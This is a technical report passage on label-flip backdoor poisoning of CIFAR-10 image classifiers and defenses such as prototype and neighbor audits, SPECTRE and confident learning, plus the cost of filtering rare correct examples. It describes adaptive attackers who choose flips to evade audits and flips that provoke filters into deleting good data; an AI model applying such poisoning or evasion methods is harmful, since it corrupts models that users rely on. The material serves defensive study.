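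This result applies only to tests that compare an example with its label. Activation clustering, which splits the features of each labeled class into two groups and treats one as suspect, performed worse on frozen features. Within the target class of the dog-to-cat attack, its AUROC was 0.903 on the poisoned model's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's. The poisoned model's learned response to the trigger helps separate the flipped images into their own group, and DINOv2 has no such response.

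### Comparing an image with class averages

The best detector in the study replaces neighbors with prototypes. The prototype μ_c of class c is the average feature vector of all images labeled c, scaled to length one. For image i with features fᵢ and label yᵢ, the score is

p(i) = max over c of ⟨fᵢ, μ_c⟩ − ⟨fᵢ, μ_yᵢ⟩,

where the angle brackets denote cosine similarity. If an image labeled "cat" has a similarity of 0.5 to the cat prototype and 0.7 to the dog prototype, its score is 0.2. An image that best matches its own label scores zero, as about 92 percent of the images do.

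Flipped images also contaminate the prototypes. In the dog-to-cat attack, 1,499 flipped images carry the label "cat" and make up about 23 percent of that class. Dey and Islam therefore use trimmed prototypes. They average each class, drop the 20 percent of images farthest from that average, and recompute the prototype from the rest. They chose 20 percent without trying other values. This is close to the true share of flips in the target class, so the trimming might help less at other flip budgets.

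On frozen DINOv2 features, the trimmed prototype audit reached an AUPRC of 0.98 for truck-to-deer and 0.73 for dog-to-cat, far above the neighbor audit. One likely reason is that FLIP concentrates its flips. It changed the labels of 1,416 dogs, 28 percent of the class, so a correctly labeled dog will often have five or six flipped dogs among its 20 neighbors. A prototype averages thousands of images, so it is less sensitive to the few flips that happen to lie nearby.

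### What retraining shows

Dey and Islam deleted the suspect images and trained a new network on the rest. In the table, SPECTRE removes 20 percent of each labeled class, or 10,000 images in total. The other three audits use frozen DINOv2 features, and each removes 2,981 images for the truck-to-deer flip and 2,728 for the dog-to-cat flip.

| Defense | Truck-to-deer: clean accuracy | Truck-to-deer: attack success | Dog-to-cat: clean accuracy | Dog-to-cat: attack success |
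|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 99.7% | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| SPECTRE | 90.9% | 1.0% | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Neighbor audit | 92.0% | 8.6% | 90.5% | 53.6% |
| Trimmed prototype audit | 92.2% | 0.2% | 91.9% | 24.3% |
| Confident learning | 91.5% | 51.3% | 90.6% | 67.3% |

The figures for no defense, SPECTRE and the prototype audit are averages over three training runs. Dey and Islam give no spread for the other two rows, so small differences from them mean little. A network trained on correct labels misclassifies 6.1 percent of dog images with the trigger as "cat" through ordinary error, so part of the remaining 24.3 percent does not come from the backdoor.

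The prototype audit removed the truck-to-deer backdoor and restored almost all of the lost accuracy, but the model still classified about a quarter of triggered dog images as cats. Attack success rates were similar for the two other pairs, at 24.6 percent for car-to-truck and 24.4 percent for cat-to-dog.

Dey and Islam tried to explain the difference with a count based on clean labels. For each pair, they counted the source images that could be given the target label and still match the labels of at least half of their neighbors. The count was zero for truck-to-deer, 72 for car-to-truck, 82 for cat-to-dog and 265 for dog-to-cat. The count separates the pair where the defense succeeded from the three where it partly failed, but does not predict how badly the defense failed. Of the 90 possible pairs, 29 have a count of zero, and Dey and Islam tested only one of them. A defender cannot calculate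 the count because it requires the correct labels.

### Why a high AUROC can mislead

On dog-to-cat, confident learning has a higher AUROC than the trimmed prototype audit. But in the comparison below, where each of the five detectors removed 2,728 images, the backdoor success rate after confident learning is 2.6 times as high as after the audit.

| Detector on DINOv2 features | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
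|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor audit | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Neighbor audit with similarity margins | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Prototype audit | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Trimmed prototype audit | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |

AUROC averages over the whole ranking, but the defender deletes only the top of it. Two hypothetical detectors each rank a set of 1,500 flipped and 48,500 correct labels. Detector A ranks 2,000 correct labels first, then all the flipped labels, then the remaining correct ones. Detector B ranks 1,350 flipped labels first and scatters the other 150 at random among the correct labels.

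| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.959 | 0.950 |
| AUPRC | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Flips removed by deleting the top 2,728 | 728 | About 1,354 |

Detector A has the higher AUROC because each flip ranks above about 96 percent of the correct labels. But the 2,000 correct labels ranked highest account for most of the deletions, so 772 flips stay in the training set, compared with about 146 for detector B.

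AUPRC handles this case much better, and in the real comparison it separates the prototype audits from the rest, but it still fails to predict some outcomes. On truck-to-deer, the neighbor audit and confident learning have similar AUPRCs (0.614 and 0.584), but the attack success rate after retraining is 8.6 percent with the neighbor audit and 51.3 percent with confident learning. Two audits can find similar numbers of flips while the examples they leave behind differ greatly in their effect on the model.

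Dey and Islam also point to smaller reversals. For example, the trimmed prototype audit ranked flips better than the untrimmed one but left a slightly more vulnerable model. These reversals are weak evidence. In this example, the difference is 2.7 percentage points, and the trimmed audit's result had a standard deviation of 2.5 across training runs.

### The price of catching 90 percent of the flips

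Another way to compare detectors is to fix the share of flips they must catch and count the correctly labeled images the defender loses. The loss filter in this table ranks images by the poisoned model's loss on their given labels.

| Detector | Clean images deleted, truck-to-deer | Clean images deleted, dog-to-cat |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed prototype audit, DINOv2 features | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Never reaches 90% |
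| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Never reaches 90% |
| Loss filter | 14,382 | 29,393 |

(Spectral signatures is an earlier filter that looks for the direction in which a class's features vary most.)

The comparison is slightly unfair to SPECTRE. Its 10,000 deletions on truck-to-deer include 1,445 flips, more than the 1,350 needed, so deleting fewer images might have been enough, but that could not explain a difference of more than a hundredfold. If the defender knew which class the attacker was targeting, SPECTRE would become competitive on dog-to-cat, catching 82.8 percent of the flips while deleting 1,739 clean images.

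The loss filter had an AUROC of 0.893 on truck-to-deer and 0.757 on dog-to-cat. Dey and Islam did not retrain a network after using it. The filter measures loss after 200 epochs, so the result is weak evidence about co-teaching and similar methods, which use the loss early in training.

The frozen encoder also saves computing time. SPECTRE needs a network trained on the poisoned data before it can score anything, and the defender must then train a second one on the cleaned data. Dey and Islam estimate the total at 2.00 training runs for SPECTRE and 1.08 for the prototype audit.

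A defender who doesn't know which labels are false cannot set a threshold to catch exactly 90 percent of the flips. The budgets used for retraining came from the neighbor audit, which deleted every image whose label disagreed with most of its neighbors. The audit's cutoff of 0.5, applied to the untrimmed prototype score, would have flagged only 61 images for truck-to-deer and three for dog-to-cat. Otsu's method, which places the cutoff where it best divides the scores into two groups, did much better without any knowledge of the flips, catching 88.3 percent of them for truck-to-deer and 70.8 percent for dog-to-cat. However, Dey and Islam did not retrain a network at those cutoffs.

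### When the attacker knows the audit

Dey and Islam also tested an adaptive attacker who knows the encoder, the scoring rule and its settings. The attacker calculates the score each candidate flip would receive, discards flips that score above a chosen limit, and keeps the remaining flips that FLIP ranks highest.

On dog-to-cat, the prototype audit found only 1.4 percent of the flips chosen to evade it, while the neighbor audit found 58.5 percent of the same flips. This alone does not show that the neighbor audit is harder to evade, because the attacker was targeting the prototype audit. Giving the attacker the same limit against each audit provides better evidence. Under that limit, 579 flips were available below the prototype score but only five below the neighbor score.

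A defender might try to surprise the attacker by switching audits. Dey and Islam tested all four combinations, deleting 5 percent of the data each time and averaging the results over three training runs.

| Audit the attacker evades | Attack success with neighbor audit | Attack success with prototype audit |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| Prototype | 22.2% | 24.2% |

Switching did not help. It made the result slightly worse against the attacker who evaded the neighbor audit, and the two-point improvement in the other case was too small to distinguish from chance. Using either audit to delete suspect images lowered the attack success rate by only 4 to 5 points compared with no defense.

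These figures also mean that the evasive attacks were weak before any defense, with success rates below 30 percent, compared with 94.7 percent for the ordinary attack. An attacker who ignored the prototype audit still had a success rate of 24.3 percent after it, almost the same as one who evaded it. Against the neighbor audit, the success rate was 53.6 percent for an attacker who ignored the defense and 13.8 percent for one who evaded it, though the numbers of deleted images differed slightly. Even when an audit found only 1.4 percent of the flips, the flips that evaded it made a poor backdoor. An attacker who judged each plan by the retrained model would probably set a looser limit and accept losing some flips.

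In the same experiment, catching more flips stopped reducing the attack success rate. Against flips chosen to evade the prototype audit, the neighbor audit caught 45.0 percent and the prototype audit caught 28.4 percent, yet the retrained models' attack success rates differed by only about two points. Dey and Islam conclude that the effect of deletion reaches a ceiling. The evidence for a general ceiling is thin, since deletion had an effect of only 4 to 5 points in this experiment. On truck-to-deer, where the attacker ignored the audit, deletion removed the backdoor almost completely.

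### How far the findings reach

All of these results come from CIFAR-10, one network architecture, one working trigger and one flip budget. A second trigger, a small patch in one corner of the image, had an attack success rate of only 32.4 percent, while Jha and colleagues had reported 99.9 percent with patches in all four corners. Dey and Islam draw no conclusions about defenses from this second trigger.

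They consider DINOv2's familiarity with images like those in CIFAR-10 their most serious limitation. A nearest-neighbor classifier on its features reaches 96.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the encoder separates the ten classes very well before the audit begins. Medical scans or satellite images may not form such clear groups. A frozen encoder is also not a defense by itself. When Jha and colleagues trained only the final layer of a pretrained vision transformer on 1,500 flipped labels designed for a ResNet-32, the attack still succeeded 40.2 percent of the time.

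The adaptive attacker is also restricted. It chooses which labels to flip, but it keeps FLIP's replacement labels and does not rerun FLIP's search to account for the audit. A stronger attacker could change the replacement labels and rerun the search, so the adaptive results are an optimistic estimate of the defenses' strength.

Dey and Islam delete images and do not test relabeling, but the precision of their audits gives some idea of what relabeling might do. At the thresholds used for retraining, 46 percent of the images flagged by the neighbor audit were flips for truck-to-deer and 37 percent for dog-to-cat, so relabeling every flagged image would have increased the number of wrong labels. With Otsu's cutoff, the untrimmed prototype audit had precisions of about 94 and 65 percent, respectively. Relabeling the images it flagged would reduce the number of wrong labels if most flips received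 their true class. It is unknown whether this would also weaken the backdoor.

### Support and contrary evidence

Earlier work on ordinary label noise supports using features learned without the suspect labels. Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, argued that a model trained on noisy labels will treat the errors it has memorized as correct. Their neighbor-based methods, which can use features from encoders trained for other tasks, outperformed most detectors that required training on the noisy labels. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) likewise describes mislabeled backdoor examples as naturally vulnerable to checks of whether the image matches its label.

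*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) cites contrary evidence that networks trained on noisy labels can learn good features even when they classify poorly. Both findings may be right. Random errors don't consistently push dogs toward cats in feature space, but 1,416 flipped dogs with nearly the same false label do. The collapse that Dey and Islam measured may therefore be specific to concentrated flips. Running their comparison with 1,500 random flips would test this.

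Evidence on how well FLIP transfers between architectures is also mixed. Jha and colleagues found that flips designed for a ResNet-32 worked on a ResNet-18 in 98.0 percent of cases. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* that FLIP works well only when the victim's architecture resembles the attacker's. They measured a success rate of 3.4 percent on a vision transformer, though their version attacked images from every class, which is harder. Dey and Islam gave attacker and victim the same architecture, so their success rates without a defense may be higher than an attacker who didn't know the victim's architecture could expect.

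Xu and colleagues also used flipped labels to build a different backdoor, and it is the best independent test of several defenses in this report. Their attack finds a natural variation in the images, often in color, and flips the labels of images that show it strongly. A generator then adds the same variation to test images as the trigger. With 1 percent of the non-target images mislabeled, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 100 percent.

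Confident learning did not isolate these flips, because the model was at least as confident in their labels as in those of many clean examples. Five training methods designed for noisy labels, including DivideMix, did not stop the attack either. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a consistent false rule from the flips, while such methods are designed for random errors. They caution that the confident learning result applies to the model, data and settings they used. Since the flipped images still look like members of their true classes, a frozen encoder might expose them, but no published test appears to have applied the prototype or neighbor audit to this attack.

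## What it costs to remove correct but hard examples

Every detector described so far also flags some correct labels. Most of these labels belong to hard examples, which are rare, ambiguous or close to a class boundary.

### Four kinds of suspect example

A defender who inspects the suspect labels in a spam dataset may find four quite different things among them.

| Kind | Example | Best response |
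|---|---|---|
| Flipped label | A phishing email that a spammer has reported as "not spam" | Correct or delete it, and look for others from the same source |
| Honest labeling error | A genuine bank notice that a tired annotator marked as spam | Correct it |
| Ambiguous example | A shop newsletter that the recipient once signed up for and no longer wants | Accept that reasonable people disagree |
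| Rare but correct example | A real lawyer's letter about an inheritance abroad, labeled legitimate, with much the same wording as a common scam | Keep it, and collect more like it |

In all four cases, the label may disagree with neighboring examples and held-out predictions, and the training loss may be high. The defender therefore cannot tell from a single suspicion score which kind of example they have found.

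Accidental label errors can be very common. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) cites a check of 1,000 random examples from the Google Emotions dataset that found label errors in 30 percent of them. Ambiguous cases can be just as common. In a credit-card study from the 1980s, loan officers were right less than half the time about whether borderline applicants would default.

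In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) separate mislabeled examples from atypical ones, which are rare but valid, and from outliers, whose features fall outside the ordinary data. They suggest filtering outliers but warn against automatically discarding atypical examples, because a dataset may need more of them.

### A small loss that falls on one group

In a hypothetical training set of 10,000 examples with two classes, an attacker has flipped 300 labels. Another 500 examples are rare but correctly labeled.

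| Group | Examples | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Rare but correct | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Other correct labels | 9,200 | 92 | 1% |
| All | 10,000 | 562 | 5.6% |

Deleting the flagged examples reduces the share of wrong labels from 3 percent to 0.3 percent and removes only 5.6 percent of the data, but the rare group loses 40 percent of its examples. If the model's accuracy on that group then falls from 80 to 60 percent, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, because the group makes up 5 percent of the data. Removing 270 flipped labels could easily raise accuracy elsewhere by more than that, so the defender would see overall accuracy improve.

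The damage from deleting rare examples depends on how they are related. Suppose a filter deletes 200 of 500 rare, correctly labeled examples. If each of the 500 is the only one of its kind, 200 kinds disappear from the training set. If there are 50 kinds with ten examples each, and the filter flags each example independently, almost every kind keeps some examples. Real filters give similar examples similar scores, so they are more likely to delete most examples of one kind and few of another.

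### Feldman's argument for fitting odd examples

Feldman (2019) explains in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* why losing one-off examples can matter. He treats each class as a mixture of subgroups, such as different species within the class "bird". Many subgroups are so rare that a training set contains only one example of each.

A one-off example may come from a subgroup that will keep appearing in future data, or from one so rare that it will hardly ever appear again. A single example is not enough to tell which. The most accurate strategy is therefore to fit all one-off examples, because a model that ignores them all loses the useful ones.

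For a training set of n correctly labeled examples, Feldman proves that

average error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ · (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong),

where

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is a subgroup's share of the population, and E is the average over possible shares. The ratio τ is the expected share of a subgroup that has supplied exactly one training example. It measures how much future data the model gets wrong, on average, for each one-off example it fails to fit.

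Feldman calculates τ for 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, meaning the kth most common subgroup is 1/k as frequent as the most common one. τ is then about 0.47/n, and about 17 percent of the training examples are one-offs. With ten balanced classes, the lowest achievable error rate is about 15 percent, and a model that does not fit the one-offs has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

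A filter that deletes a one-off example has a similar effect, because the model must then guess or generalize from other data to get that subgroup right.

### When the argument holds

The argument has four main premises, and each can fail.

Removing a correct but hard example does more harm when the model cannot infer its label from the rest of the data. If a model can infer the label of a rare bird from pictures of other birds, deleting the only picture of that bird does little harm. This may often be true of a model that starts from a large pretrained encoder, which was already trained on many kinds of image.

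**Fitting one example helps with others like it.** Feldman calls this coupling. He argues that it holds for nearest-neighbor rules and proves it for linear classifiers with many features when the subgroups are sufficiently unrelated. He expects deep networks to behave similarly but does not prove it.

**Rare subgroups make up a substantial part of the data.** If hardly any subgroups have a share near 1/n, τ is negligible. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings carry over to more typical datasets.

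Fitting one-off examples helps only if their labels are more likely to be right than any alternative, and an attacker can weaken this premise by flipping those labels. In the Zipf example, about 8,500 of the 50,000 examples are one-offs, meaning each is the only example from its subgroup. If an attacker can flip 3 percent of the dataset's labels and uses all 1,500 flips on one-offs, about 18 percent of the one-offs will be mislabeled. In a two-class problem, a model that fits them would still be right on about 82 percent of these subgroups, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Guessing would be better only if the attacker flipped more than 4,250 one-offs, or 8.5 percent of the whole dataset.

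The argument is not a reason to keep a false label in a large subgroup. Feldman points out that the other examples in that subgroup can reveal the correct label, so fitting the false one is unnecessary and can be harmful.

### What happens when researchers remove memorized examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They define the memorization of example i as

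P(model trained with i predicts its label) − P(model trained without i predicts its label).

When the model fits its training data, the first term is close to 1. Memorization is then roughly the probability that a held-out prediction differs from the label, and confident learning uses the same disagreement as a sign that the label may be wrong.

Measuring this directly would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70 percent of the training set. For every example, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. They used the same networks to estimate the influence of each training example on each test image.

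On ImageNet, about 32 percent of the training examples had memorization scores of at least 0.3. They included mislabeled images and outliers as well as atypical ones, yet removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

In a second experiment, on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang traced the harm to particular test images. They looked for memorized training examples that raised the chance of a correct prediction on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 pairs of training example and test image that met this threshold. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended on a single training example. They then trained networks with and without the training examples in these pairs, which make up at most 2 percent of the training set.

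| Test images | Accuracy with the full training set | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 influenced images | 72.1% | 45.4% |

Almost all of the lost accuracy came from the 888 images. This supports Feldman's claim that a memorized example can help the model with a few similar cases but make little difference elsewhere.

The experiment probably overstates the harm an ordinary filter would do, because Feldman and Zhang chose examples they already knew to be influential. Part of the effect comes from flaws in the dataset. The strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80 percent of the pairs had weaker influence, and most of those came from different sets of photographs.

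Most memorized examples were much less useful than these. About 18,100 CIFAR-100 training examples had memorization scores above 0.25, but at most 1,015 of them strongly helped the model classify even one test image. The review *SoK* (2023) also stresses that not every memorized example from the tail helps with a test example. A defender could delete many memorized examples with little loss of accuracy, but would need to know which ones.

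### Majority and consensus filters

Filtering involves a trade-off between missing wrong labels and deleting correct ones. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011, first published in 1999), Brodley and Friedl measured both errors for two ways of combining models. They trained a decision tree, a nearest-neighbor classifier and a linear classifier by four-fold cross-validation. A majority filter deletes an example if at least two of the three held-out predictions contradict its label, and a consensus filter deletes it only if all three do.

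One of their five datasets classifies land cover from satellite measurements. They added random errors between classes that experts often confuse, at a nominal rate of 20 percent, which made 435 of the 3,063 training labels wrong.

| Filter | Wrong labels kept | Correct labels deleted | Nearest-neighbor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 435 (100%) | 0 | 76.5% |
| Majority | 79 (18%) | 539 (20%) | 85.0% |
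| Consensus | 182 (42%) | 193 (7%) | 82.8% |

Accuracy was 87.3 percent with no added errors and no filter. The majority filter recovered more of the lost accuracy even though it deleted more correct labels than wrong ones. Brodley and Friedl found that keeping bad data generally did more harm than losing good data. They recommend majority filters when data is plentiful and consensus filters when it is scarce.

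At this noise level, the nearest-neighbor filter alone deleted 24 percent of the correct labels. The consensus filter, which requires all three models to agree, deleted 7 percent. It would have deleted only 1.4 percent if all three models had the same 24 percent error rate and made independent mistakes, so the models probably found many of the same examples hard.

Overall accuracy can be badly misleading, as it was for one fire-danger dataset that labels days in an Australian region as having no fire (class 1) or a fire of increasing severity (classes 2 to 8). With no label errors added, the majority filter cut the number of fire days in the training set from 972 to 49, but the number of days without fire only from 2,481 to about 2,096. Filtering still improved the decision tree's overall accuracy, because about 70 percent of the test days had no fire. A model trained on the filtered data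 would rarely predict a fire.

Brodley and Friedl suspect that the severity labels were too subjective or the measurements too weak to separate the classes. Some of the deleted labels may therefore have been wrong, but a filter that removes 95 percent of the fire days makes the data useless for predicting fires. Counting deletions by class would have revealed this before training.

### Effects on small groups in recent studies

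*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found a similar failure in sample selection when it tested co-teaching on DermaMNIST, a set of small images of skin lesions, with 20 percent instance-dependent noise. Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labeled images from the largest class. In two small classes, it discarded every correctly labeled image early in training, and its final accuracy on both was zero. Correct labels in those classes had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in the dataset, so no single loss threshold could have separated correct labels from wrong ones. DISC, another selection method, also discarded every correctly labeled image in one of the two classes.

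*Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) reports that existing relabeling methods correct labels less accurately in rare classes and can add errors there. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that filtering might remove a minority class or group from a dataset entirely.

Cleaning can also fail to improve a model overall. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) applied three detectors to a dataset of 870,514 apps used to predict which apps Google will remove from its store. Deleting the 7,598 apps that all three flagged lowered the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks apps, by only 0.0003. One detector flagged 264,694 apps, about 30% of the data, and deleting them lowered AUC by 0.0232. The test labels also contained errors, which may have hidden some of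 the benefit of cleaning.

Leaving wrong labels in place can also harm small groups, particularly if the errors are concentrated in one of them, because the model learns to associate the false label with that group. *GFLC* (2025) therefore proposes a relabeling method that accounts for fairness between groups.

A defender who knows an attack's target can lose much less clean data. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) first looks for the test example that the attacker wants the model to misclassify, then deletes the training examples responsible. Against four attacks, it generally removed less than 0.2 percent of the clean training data. On one image attack, it removed at most 0.03 percent, compared with the 4.3 percent that Peri and colleagues reported for their neighbor-based filter. Removing so little clean data depends on finding the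 right target first.

### Telling hard examples from wrong ones

Several methods are meant to separate hard examples from wrong labels by measuring how the model's outputs change during training. In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) track the margin, which is the logit for the given label minus the highest logit for any other class. The area under the margin (AUM) is the average margin over the training epochs. A correctly labeled picture of an uncommon dog breed may have a low margin at first, but the model usually learns to give "dog" the highest logit. If a picture of a bird is labeled "dog", correctly labeled birds keep training the model to predict "bird", so the picture's average margin stays low or negative.

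To set a cutoff without a trusted set, Pleiss and colleagues create deliberately false labels:

1. Move a random sample of training examples into an invented extra class. With c real classes and N examples, the sample has N/(c + 1) examples.
2. Train a network and stop before the learning rate first drops, when the network has not yet memorized most of the difficult labels.
3. Find the AUM value that 99 percent of the invented labels fall below.
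4. Flag every real label at or below that value.
5. Repeat with a different sample, so that every example is checked.

On the standard CIFAR-100 training set, with no added errors, deleting the 13 percent of examples that AUM flagged reduced test error from 33.0 to 31.8 percent. INCV, an earlier filter, deleted 27 percent and raised the error to 38.2 percent. Feldman and Zhang's deletions also hurt accuracy, unlike AUM's, so which examples a filter deletes matters more than how many. But Pleiss and colleagues measured only average error and could have missed losses in small subgroups. They warn that automatic cleaning may create or amplify biases.

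AUM also performed poorly on consistent errors. When 40 percent of each CIFAR-10 class had the same false label, deleting the flagged examples reduced test error only from 43.7 to 41.3 percent, while the best competing method reached 16.0 percent. Suppose the model matches its training labels by giving every bird a 60 percent probability of "bird" and a 40 percent probability of "dog". A bird mislabeled "dog" then has a margin of ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4. AUM sets its cutoff using examples deliberately assigned to an invented class. If the model gives that class a probability of 1/11 and the true class the rest, those examples have a margin of about −2.3, far below that of the mislabeled birds.

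An attacker can raise label noise to 40 percent in one small subgroup with very few flips, although Pleiss and colleagues consider such heavy, systematic noise uncommon in practice.

### Which examples does a model forget first?

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) split the training set in half. They train a network on the first half until it fits every label, then continue training on the second half alone. A first-half example's forgetting time is the epoch in this second stage after which the network never again predicts the example's label.

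The network should forget wrong labels quickly when it trains on the second half of the data, because that half contains many similar examples with correct labels. A rare example has few similar examples there, so little contradicts its label. In a test with subgroups of very different sizes, the time the network took to learn an example depended strongly on how rare the example was, but the time it took to forget one barely did.

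The table gives the AUROC for finding 10 percent random label errors.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| When the network learns the example for good | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| How often it predicts the label during the first stage | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Its total confidence in the label during the first stage | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.958 | 0.926 |

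Maini and colleagues state that forgetting time outperforms the alternatives on every dataset, but their figures show one simpler score doing better on each of these two datasets. The better evidence comes from removing examples and retraining. Deleting the examples that the network learned last hurt accuracy more than deleting examples at random. Deleting the examples it forgot first improved accuracy when the data contained errors, and did less harm than random deletion on data without added errors.

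Their theoretical analysis assumes that the second half contains no wrong labels. If an attacker flips the labels on 60 of 100 fake invoices and the defender splits the data at random, each half will contain about 30 fake invoices with false labels and 20 with correct ones. Training on the second half then reinforces the false label, so the network may forget the correct labels first. A defender could avoid this by using a trusted set as the second half, but that set would need to include fake invoices.

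### Later methods and the missing adversarial test

More recent methods also look at how predictions change over time:

- *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* uses the observation that the model's confidence in a correct label typically rises faster than its confidence in any other class, even when the example is hard.
- *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) counts the epochs in which the prediction contradicts the label. Clear examples with correct labels have low counts, clear examples with wrong labels have high ones, and hard examples fall in between.
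- *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with mixed agreement for hard examples and persistent disagreement for wrong labels.

All three patterns can disappear if the attacker's false label is the most common one in a subgroup, because the model then learns to predict it.

Pleiss and colleagues tested AUM on random, class-dependent and naturally occurring errors, and Maini and colleagues simulated only random flips. None of the later papers appears to report a test on flips chosen by an attacker either. The taxonomy by Seedat and colleagues covers uniform, class-dependent and instance-dependent errors but has no category for adversarial ones. The taxonomy also lists 18 earlier scoring methods, none of which had a quantitative test on rare but correct examples. Seedat and colleagues designed their benchmark of 13 methods to provide such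 tests.

### What each response does to hard examples

The invented dataset of 10,000 examples can also be used to compare responses. The human reviewer in the last row makes no mistakes.

| Response to the 562 flagged examples | Share of training weight on wrong labels | What happens to the 500 rare examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | All keep their correct labels |
| Filtering | 0.3% | 200 disappear |
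| Down-weighting to 0.25 | 1.0% | 200 keep a quarter of their weight |
| Relabeling | 3.2% | 200 receive false labels |
| Human review | 0.3% | All keep their correct labels |

Relabeling is the most harmful response for the rare group. With two classes, relabeling reduces the number of wrong labels only if the filter's precision is above 50 percent. Here it is 48 percent, so the total number of wrong labels rises slightly. Within the rare group, the share of wrong labels rises from zero to 40 percent. Even a relabeling method that reduces errors overall can teach the model a false rule about a small group. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* assumes perfect relabeling to compare detectors fairly, so its results don't include this harm.

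Down-weighting keeps some information about every subgroup. A flexible network may still fit a one-off example with a quarter of the usual weight, because no other example contradicts it. It may fit an isolated flipped label for the same reason, so down-weighting can preserve the effect of both. Choosing weights by difficulty is also risky. *LiLAW* (2025) learns separate weights for examples of different difficulty, and in one of its tests, the 25 examples with the highest "hard" weights all had wrong labels.

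Human review is the only response in the table that can remove flips without losing rare examples. Brodley and Friedl describe a method from 1996 that picks out atypical examples for an expert to classify as errors or exceptions. In the invented dataset, the reviewer would check 562 examples and find that almost half are flipped. If that is too many to check, the defender could automatically delete flagged examples from large groups and have the reviewer check only those from small groups, where each deletion does more harm.

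Real reviewers also make mistakes, especially on ambiguous examples. Three published maps of global land cover agreed on only about 20 percent of the Earth's land surface. Reviewers may lack the knowledge to judge a rare case, such as an uncommon skin disease, and reject a correct label because it looks strange. It is safer to let them answer "unsure" and to keep those examples with a lower weight.

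### Provoking the filter into deleting good data

An attacker can choose label flips that make the filter delete correctly labeled examples. Koh and colleagues mention this risk, but they designed their own attacks to get past filters. No published experiment appears to optimize label flips to make a filter discard useful data.

Brodley and Friedl's results show that even random errors have this effect to some extent. On the land-cover data, the majority filter deleted about 468 correct labels when 106 labels were wrong and about 627 when 900 were wrong, or roughly one more correct label for every five additional errors.

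An attacker who chooses which labels to flip could do much better. In the earlier example of 100 fake invoices, 51 flips can make a filter based on simple disagreement delete the 49 correct labels, almost one for each flip. Without the filter, the model would have been nearly undecided about fake invoices, but after filtering, every remaining label in this group is false.

A consensus filter would make this harder, because several different models would all have to learn the false majority before it deleted anything, but it would also miss more flips elsewhere. Capping the share of examples the filter may delete from any one group would preserve some correct labels, but the false labels would still outnumber them.

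Human review could expose the attack. If a reviewer checks the 49 flagged invoices and finds every label correct, something else in the data must have caused the model to predict different ones. The defender should then inspect the similar emails that the filter did not flag, where the 51 false labels are.
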